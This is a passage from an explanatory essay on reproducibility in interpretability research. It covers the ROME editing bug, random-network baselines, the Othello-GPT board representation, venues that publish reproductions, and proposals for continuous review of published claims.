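Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same fault and measured it. In GPT-2-XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 for ordinary edits and 0.04 for the edits that break the model. The worst of those edits raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 69 to about 26,000. When the code used the averaged key throughout, the highest perplexity was 71.

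Yang and colleagues also found when the two keys differ so much. In nearly all the harmful edits to GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single token at the very start of the prompt. These models represent the first token very differently from later ones, possibly in part because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. Putting random words before the subject removed the difference. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral avoided the problem because their tokenizers add a special token at the start. When Yang and colleagues removed that token, these models collapsed too.

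Gupta and colleagues (not the team behind InterpBench) tested two corrected versions on GPT-J. The score in the table combines three percentages: how often the new fact takes hold, how often it carries over to paraphrases, and how often unrelated facts stay the same.

| 5,000 edits of GPT-J | Released code | Averaged key throughout | Bare key throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each edit made on a fresh model | 89.32 | 92.22 | 91.42 |
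| All edits made in turn on one model | 57.53 | 80.20 | 75.64 |

Using either key alone works much better than mixing the two. But the gain is small for edits on a fresh model, and GPT-2-XL showed none (89.35 before and 89.18 after), so a reader who tested only single edits and looked only at averages had little reason to suspect the code.

When Yang and colleagues made this correction and used the averaged key throughout, the formerly harmful edits became harmless, but most of them also stopped working. In GPT-2-XL, the new fact took hold in only 5% of them. The edits had been made for prompts with words before the subject, but the test prompts still began with the subject. Adding random words before the subject in the test prompts raised the success rate to 100%, although only 17% of those edits carried over to paraphrases.

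### What a random network would score

Some analyses show structure in any data. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" regions using the standard methods of the time. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold, about 5% of tests on pure noise look significant.

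*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adapts the dead salmon experiment to BERT, a language model from 2018, by replacing its trained weights with random ones. Some activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive. Correcting for multiple tests removes most such flukes, but a probe trained on the random network also predicted sentiment better than chance, and no correction removes that result. The average of a sentence's activations, even random ones, still carries information about which words the sentence contains, and words like "awful" help predict sentiment.

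The remedy is to run the whole analysis on many random networks with the same architecture and see how often they do as well as the trained one. If $T$ is the score, such as probe accuracy, and $B$ is the number of random networks, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random networks with a score of at least } T\}}{B + 1}.$$

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, $p = 4/101 \approx 0.04$. With 20 random networks, $p$ can fall below 0.05, since its smallest possible value is 1/21.

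The paper applies this test to three earlier kinds of finding, with 100 random networks each.

| What the probe predicts | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer beat guessing by a wide margin. No layer was distinguishable from the random networks. |
| Part of speech of each word | BERT | Only the middle layers beat the random networks, by much less than they beat a simple baseline. |
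| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160m | The final layers clearly beat networks with random layers on top of the trained embeddings. |

In the geography test, the word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. Trained layers did slightly better than random ones, and the gap became clear near the final layers. A researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited the model's layers with information that was mostly in the word embeddings.

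This probe can't measure what the trained layers add on this task, so the sentiment result doesn't show that BERT has no representation of sentiment. The paper makes the same point about parts of speech, and suggests that a target that can't be read from the individual words would be a better test.

Retraining a large model, or even randomising all its weights, may be inconvenient, but some alternatives take a single forward pass. A checker can shuffle the labels, randomise the weights of one block, or rotate the activations at one layer. These checks test different things. Shuffling the labels shows how well the probe can fit noise, and randomising a block shows how much that block contributes. For circuits, the natural baseline is a random circuit of the same size. In one of the AI-written studies that Bai and colleagues examined, ablating the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect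 of ablating random components.

An explanation that beats a random network can still be wrong. Rival circuits like those in the two-bit network can both pass this test, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that such redundancy is a deeper problem than chance findings.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

A finding can beat every baseline and still describe the network in an unhelpful way. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. The model never saw a board, yet they could recover the position of every piece from its activations. When they changed the activations to represent a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on that board.

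Only a non-linear probe, which is itself a small neural network, could recover the board. Linear probes, which look for a single direction per square and colour, did much worse. This suggested that the model stores the board in a non-linear form, which would have been a problem for interpretability methods that assume features are directions.

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda worked on the released model for about 20 hours and found that, contrary to the original study, it represents the board linearly. He noticed neurons that fired on every other move, and one that responded to a white piece on D1 and a black one on E2 on odd moves, but to the opposite colours on even moves. Because the model plays both sides, it stores pieces as "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as "black" and "white".

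The linear probe failed to recover a piece's colour because the model represents whether the piece belongs to the current player or the opponent. If a square's activation along some direction is +1 for the current player's piece and −1 for the opponent's, a black piece gives +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Over a whole game, the direction therefore carries no information about colour. A non-linear probe can recover the colour by combining the activation with whose turn it is.

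Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then measured the difference.

| Method of predicting each square | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on a random network | 37.0% |
| Most common colour for that square at that move | 61.8% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
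| Linear probe for mine, theirs or empty | 99.6% |

The table also shows why one baseline may not be enough. The 75% looks strong compared with the result for a random network, but much weaker compared with a guess that ignores the model.

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions by adding them to its activations to flip a piece, then comparing its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 0.12 for the original, more complicated intervention and 2.72 for no intervention. When they removed a piece instead, the averages were 0.02, 0.11 and 2.73. They also found that late in the game, the model often computes its legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable, so it may also use a simpler method.

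They stress that none of this contradicts Li and colleagues, whose central claim, that the model tracks the board, gained support. Wattenberg co-wrote both papers. Both write-ups include thanks to the original team for its release, and Nanda writes that the project wouldn't have been possible without the weights, dataset and code. As with the Clock and Pizza checkpoints, using the original weights avoided any doubt about whether a retrained model differed from the original.

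### New prompts and models

Later studies tested how far the Othello result extends. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) examined smaller networks and found a linear representation of the board even in a model with one layer and one head, which made legal moves about 95% of the time. Changing that representation had no causal effect on the model's moves, so a model can contain a readable board without using it. The same kind of change did affect moves in a network with four layers and one head per layer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, covered many more architectures by training seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and matched their activations to the board with up to 99% accuracy.

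In their work on copied and recalled facts, Ortu and colleagues reported that multiplying two heads' attention to the copied word by five in GPT-2 small raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. Dotsinski and colleagues came close to this result, with a rise from 5% to 46%. In Llama 3.1 8B, which the original study didn't cover, they found that the same kind of intervention raised the share only from 15% to 22%.

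Over half of the prompts were about cars or computers, and in nearly all of those the answer is the company that makes a product. The product's name usually begins with that answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". When Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the GPT-2 prompts by topic, strengthening the two heads made true answers the majority for cars, computers and telecoms. For every other topic, the model still mostly copied the false answer. The finding that the subject's position matters for recalling a fact may have the same cause, because the subject of those prompts contains the answer.

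Rephrasing the prompt had as much effect as the intervention. When the repeated sentence became a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"), GPT-2 small gave the true answer in 49.8% of cases with no change to its heads. When the two heads were also strengthened, the reported share was 94%, but this counts only prompts where the model gave one of the two expected answers. Of 4,329 prompts, 2,751 got the true answer, 175 the false one and 1,403 something else, so the share of all prompts was 64%. Dotsinski and colleagues explain this in a note, but a reader who copied the 94% without it would greatly overstate how often the model gave the true answer.

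### The case against rerunning

Some researchers doubt that rerunning published code is worthwhile. Chris Drummond argued in 2009 that a finding gains support when it still holds after the experiment is changed, and that an exact repeat leaves out every change that could be informative. Edward Raff reported in 2019 that he had tried to implement 255 machine learning papers and succeeded with 162. He deliberately avoided using the authors' code so that success would depend on what the papers described. Miller, who rebuilt other teams' circuit experiments while writing AutoCircuit, says exact reimplementation makes a researcher much more likely to notice bugs and poor design choices.

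The faults in this section are a small and unsystematic sample, but they allow a rough test of the objection.

| Fault | Would rerunning the code reveal it? | Would an independent reimplementation? |
|---|---|---|
| ROME mixes two keys | No. The published scores come out again. | Yes, if the checker tries both versions on the edits that break the model |
| A correlation uses only 20 examples | No. The code gives 0.66 every time. | Yes. MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions and got 0.72. |
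| GPT-2 prompts don't meet the stated filter | No | Yes, if the checker also rebuilds the dataset |
| Scripts are missing or a notebook is broken | Yes | No |
| Othello-GPT stores "mine", not "black" | No | No. The original experiment was sound, and the discovery took a new analysis. |

This evidence suggests that the critics are largely right about rerunning code by itself. Shared code can also spread a mistake. Gupta and colleagues note that research on interpretability and on making models forget information often uses ROME, and anyone who built on the official code inherited the mixed keys. A team that implemented the published equation would have avoided them.

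But the objection is a weaker argument against releasing code. That team would have had a version of ROME that didn't break models, but no explanation of why everyone else's version did. Both groups that explained the failure found the cause by reading the official code, then changed the keys and ran it again.

Miller concedes that understanding and rebuilding someone else's experiment takes a lot of time and brings little reward, and says he did it mostly because he needed the library anyway. Rerunning one figure may take an afternoon. Miller also expects exact replication to be straightforward when the code is open, which seems optimistic given the repairs that Dotsinski and colleagues had to make. Their final experiments took 57 hours of computing, and tests and failed runs took another 40.5.

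Someone who can reimplement only one experiment should pick the one that the main claim depends on and write it from the paper before reading the released scoring code, because it is easy to copy a choice from the code without noticing. The checker can then run both programs on the same prompt with the same weights and compare the token IDs, activations, replacement values and score, in that order. The first mismatch shows where to look. For ROME, a single edit with a one-word subject would have been enough to find the discrepancy, because the token IDs and the value $v$ would have matched but the denominators would not.

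## Who asks for code and who rewards checking

A checker needs the authors' released code to find where two programs diverge, and then needs somewhere to publish the finding. Conferences and journals affect both, since they decide what to ask of authors and what to accept from checkers.

### What the main venues ask of authors

Interpretability papers appear at machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, at the computational linguistics conference ACL, and in the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR). None of these four venues requires authors to release their code to have an ordinary paper accepted.

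NeurIPS authors have to submit a completed checklist with their paper. In the 2025 version, one question was whether the paper gives open access to the data and code, with enough instructions to reproduce the main results. Authors could answer no. The guidelines encouraged releasing code, but reviewers could not reject a paper just for lacking it unless the code was central to the contribution, as in a new benchmark. Another question was whether the paper discloses everything needed to reproduce the main results, with or without code. Authors can answer yes in good faith and still be wrong if they overlook a detail like Sheng and Fu's tie-breaking rule.

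ICML encourages authors to submit code but doesn't require it. The checklist for ACL papers covers hyperparameters, the computing budget, whether a result comes from one run or several, and the settings of any existing packages the authors used. That last item could prompt an interpretability researcher to look up a library's defaults. ACL also publishes the completed checklists. For example, its online record of the 2026 paper by Lan and colleagues links to theirs.

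TMLR reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested. They don't require novelty, so a careful reproduction has a better chance there than at a conference that selects for new ideas. The journal also has a reproducibility certification for such papers.

### Two tracks for reproductions

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) has for years been the main outlet for studies that repeat other people's machine learning experiments. In 2026 it became an official track of NeurIPS. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the arrangement as an experiment.

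TMLR reviews the papers. Once it has accepted a paper with a reproducibility certification, the MLRC organisers only check that the paper suits the track. Authors could register their interest during TMLR's review or nominate their paper after acceptance, and TMLR's area chairs could also nominate papers. Papers accepted to the track remain TMLR publications, and their authors present them at NeurIPS in Sydney in December. The organisers scheduled the announcement of accepted papers for 7 October 2026, so the number that concern interpretability is not yet known.

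The track welcomes confirmations, partial replications and failures, as well as studies of AI tools that replicate papers. But the original study has to come from a top machine learning conference or journal and date from 2025 or later. The date alone excludes the IOI circuit, ROME and the study by Ortu and colleagues, so the reproduction of the Ortu study that Dotsinski and colleagues published in TMLR in 2025 would not qualify. Anthropic's rhyme study is recent enough, but it doesn't qualify because Anthropic published it on its own website. TMLR can still publish reproductions of all these studies, but they won't get a place at NeurIPS through this track.

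BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on interpreting language models, has a 2026 track for papers of up to six pages that reproduce an established interpretability result and add something, such as a random baseline, an effect size, or a test on a new model. The organisers write that this kind of work is "typically challenging to publish".

They also ran a Reproducibility Challenge, with submissions through the special track's page. BlackboxNLP lists four themes:

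- Baselines: tune the original baselines properly, or add stronger ones.
- Ablation: use the original code to find out which parts of a method produce its gains. (Ablation here means removing part of a method, not replacing an activation.)
- Generalizability: try the method on other models, on other tasks or with other tools.
- Benchmarking and evaluation: apply different metrics, or ask people whether the method is useful in practice.

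A checker can work on the ablation theme only if the original authors released their code. The other three themes could be checked with a reimplementation, though that would take longer.

The organisers explicitly welcome negative results. They say that critical studies of interpretability methods often lack a suitable venue because their scope is narrow. Their own reading list supports this, since they cite two of its seven works as LessWrong posts and three as preprints. One of the LessWrong posts reports that activation oracles, a recent interpretability tool, are hard to use. That finding would help anyone about to spend a month on them, but it is difficult to turn into a full conference paper.

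| | MLRC track at NeurIPS | BlackboxNLP special track |
|---|---|---|
| Studies that authors can check | Papers from top machine learning venues, 2025 onwards | Established interpretability results |
| Who reviews the check | TMLR, then the organisers for fit | The workshop, double-blind |
| Is a plain confirmation enough? | Yes, if it is rigorous | The organisers want added tests or statistics |
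| Rule on the checker's own code | Release "strongly recommended", with a copy at Software Heritage | None in the call |
| Decisions due | 7 October 2026 | 8 September 2026 |

BlackboxNLP meets in Budapest at the end of October, so its accepted reproductions haven't been presented publicly yet either. Neither track requires researchers who check a paper to publish their code. If a reproduction without code disagrees with the original, a third researcher has to start again from two written descriptions.

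### Checking outside conferences

Much of the checking in this field has happened online, including Nanda's work on sparse autoencoders and Othello-GPT, and the overnight correction to Bloom's code.

Anthropic has also published outsiders' checks alongside some of its own articles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), about how small networks represent more features than they have dimensions, includes comments from invited researchers at other organisations, some of whom had replicated parts of it. This suited toy models because an outsider can train them quickly from a description. For an article about Claude, an invited researcher without access to the model can only comment on the argument or try the method on another model. Anthropic also chooses whom to invite, so the comments are a weaker safeguard than an uninvited check.

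Forum posts have no such gatekeeper. In 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that some Claude models can sometimes notice a concept that an experimenter has inserted into their activations. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* (2026) considers three explanations: the ability might be general to large models that have been through post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), specific to Anthropic's way of training, or specific to the most advanced Claude models. The post tests the first explanation on a large open model and reports that the result did not replicate. The other two remain possible, so Lindsey's result on Claude may still be accurate. A conference might well have rejected a single failed replication on one model, but it is useful to anyone planning to monitor AI systems through such self-reports.

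According to Lan and colleagues, Second Look Research aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety research in one central place. An organisation with that purpose can choose to replicate a result because others rely on it, even if a confirmation would be too dull for most venues to publish.

### A proposal for continuous review

Lan and colleagues argue that the field loses much of what its informal checks find. Their example is a comment under a LessWrong post about the IOI circuit. A researcher had retested the circuit with causal scrubbing, a method that replaces activations wherever the proposed explanation implies that doing so shouldn't matter. The circuit held up less well than expected from its published score, recovering only fractions of the original logit difference. The commenter was unsure how to interpret the numbers. Someone may have resolved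 this since, but people who read only the IOI paper won't know about the retest or the question it raised.

They propose a system with three parts to supplement peer review.

The first is a shared platform where researchers could post failed replications, partial results or objections to a single plot at any time after publication. The posts would link to the code and data, and others could continue an experiment its author had abandoned.

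The second is a set of guidelines that come from these discussions. A user might propose that every circuit study include a certain test and cite experiments where that test exposed a mistake. Others would argue against the proposal with their own experiments. Regulators and professional auditors could then use the guidelines that survived these objections, along with the arguments behind them.

The third part traces each claim to the plots, experiments and assumptions it depends on. If one of these turned out to be wrong, the system would lower its estimate of the claim and alert people who follow that claim. For example, after the mixed keys in ROME's official code were discovered, a record of dependencies could have identified the later studies that had used the code. There are too many claims to trace by hand, so Lan and colleagues want AI agents to do most of the tracing and people to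 check for invented links.

They cite three precedents: MIAME, the reporting standard for microarray experiments; GRADE, which doctors and methodologists use to rate the certainty of medical evidence; and High Integrity C++, a set of programming rules for software in cars and aircraft. MIAME is probably the closest model, because a reader can check whether a paper reports the required facts without deciding whether its conclusion is true. GRADE works best when several trials address the same question, but few circuits have had even one independent study.

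Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with medicine also has a danger: passing a checklist can make a study seem more rigorous than it is. In an invented audit in their appendix, a hospital uses a model to label patients' descriptions as urgent when they suggest a heart attack, and researchers claim to have found the components responsible. The auditors fix the model version, seeds and prompts, confirm that the corrupted prompts are realistic, and reproduce the main plots. They find a problem only when they examine the metric, the probability of the word "urgent". Patching can raise this probability just by making unrelated words less probable. When the auditors use the logit difference between "urgent" and "non urgent" instead, several of the supposedly important components have no effect or the opposite effect. The study would have passed a checklist that covered only files,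 seeds and successful reruns.

Some researchers will object that the field is too young for standards, or that its methods change too fast. Lan and colleagues reply that techniques such as activation patching have lasted, and that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision. Their reply seems right for reporting rules, which don't restrict anyone's choice of experiment, but it is less convincing for rules about which tests a circuit must pass, because researchers still disagree about what those tests measure.

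The practical obstacle is that the platform has no users yet, as they concede. They hope to recruit some through surveys and workshops.

### What anyone has counted

Nobody appears to have counted how many interpretability papers come with working code, or how many of the field's claims other researchers have replicated.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collected data that could partly answer the second question. They argue that researchers should state interpretability claims in the language of causal inference, and as a pilot study they had Claude Opus 4.5 annotate 186 claims from 50 papers. For each claim, the model was to look for replication evidence in later papers, GitHub issues, forum posts and authors' own corrections, then record the result as replicated, partially replicated, failed, or no evidence found.

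Their summary of the findings gives no totals for this column, and they mention that the replication tables are commented out of their analysis script. Somebody could probably add up the entries from the annotations they published, which omit the papers' names. The total would need careful handling, because "no evidence" may mean that nobody tried or that the search missed a comment on a forum. In a check of 43 claims against the original papers, 16% of the annotations needed correcting, mostly because they gave the wrong location for a claim.

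Joshi and colleagues do report how often a claim's wording goes beyond its evidence. They use a ladder with three rungs:

1. Association. A probe can read the sentiment of a review from the activations.
2. Intervention. Changing the activations changes the output, on average over the tested prompts.
3. Counterfactual. For this particular input, the output would have been different if the activation had been different.

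Words such as "encodes" and "the circuit" count as third-rung language, while activation patching provides second-rung evidence. By this standard, 99 of the 185 scorable claims (53.5%) were worded more strongly than the method justified. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate of overstatement, at 64%.

These percentages depend a good deal on how the claims were coded. Reclassifying claims whose only fault was a conventional verb or a definite article lowers the overall figure to 47%. When the same Claude model repeated the work through an automated pipeline with a fixed prompt, it found a gap in only 41.9% of claims. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that the findings are unreliable, since "encodes" is often shorthand for "can be read from".

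The wording of a claim matters to anyone planning a replication because it determines what to test. A researcher who repeats the IOI ablations and gets the same numbers has confirmed that removing those heads changes the output in those sentences. Confirming that the heads form "the" circuit would also require ruling out other circuits.

The paper ends with a checklist for authors that contradicts the study's own annotation rules. The checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association, which a probe is enough to support. The annotation rules put "encodes" on the third rung, so an author who followed the checklist and supported that claim with a probe would still be marked as having a two-rung gap.

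No field-wide data exist on whether released code works. The checks described earlier cover too few repositories, chosen too unsystematically, to give a rate for the field. A proper audit would be feasible. At about three and a half hours per repository, one person could examine a random sample of 100 papers in 350 hours, or roughly nine working weeks. Recording only whether a repository exists and contains a script for the main figure would be much quicker and would still provide information that no one has now.

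### Who pays and who benefits

Authors bear the cost of a good release, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a team needs $c$ hours to prepare its code, and each of $n$ later researchers saves $s$ hours by having it. The release saves time overall when

$$n s > c,$$

but the team comes out ahead only if its own benefit $b$, in citations, collaborations or time saved later, is worth more than $c$. With invented numbers, a release that takes 30 hours and saves ten people 20 hours each gains the field 170 hours. If the team values its own benefit at 10 hours, it will still start its next paper instead. It also risks somebody finding a mistake, and that comes on top of the commercial and legal reasons that make companies withhold code.

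Researchers also have little incentive to check published work. Lan and colleagues write that authors work to deadlines that reward new papers, while "cleaning work" brings little prestige, especially if it concerns one small part of a paper. A full check can take as long as a modest new experiment. If it confirms the original, few people will cite it, and if it doesn't, the checker may face a long argument with more senior researchers.

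So people who want credit for checking often present it as something else. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, retested six published circuits, including IOI, and their paper appeared at NeurIPS. Its main contribution is a set of statistical tests, with software for running them. The three strictest are:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit should be as likely to outscore the full model as the reverse.
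- Independence: with the circuit knocked out, the rest of the model's performance should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added for comparison.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled with Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction heads | Fail | Pass | Pass |
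| Python function documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing a range of years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

(The caption of the original results table says that a tick means the test rejected its null hypothesis. It must mean the opposite, because the null hypothesis in each of these tests is that the circuit has the desired property.)

These tests are demanding, and Shi and colleagues stress that the circuits that fail them are still far from random parts of the network. In two of the circuits, they could remove 20% of the edges with little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model. These findings about well-known results are valuable, and they reached a leading conference because they came with a new method. Miller and colleagues likewise built a software library while rescoring other teams' circuits. A researcher who reran the original experiments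 and found that they worked would have had much less to submit.

The new tracks reduce this pressure, since a reproduction can now count as a publication and earn a conference presentation. Lan and colleagues would also give credit for smaller pieces of work. On their platform, researchers would have public profiles showing their reviews, negative results and corrections, much as programmers show employers their contributions on GitHub. They admit that this would help a career only if employers accepted it.

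Authors can also improve their side of the inequality by preparing the release during the project, which lowers $c$. A team's $b$ can also be larger than it expects, as it was for Jacopin when he reused his saved results and for Kenneth Li and colleagues when Nanda reanalysed Othello-GPT.
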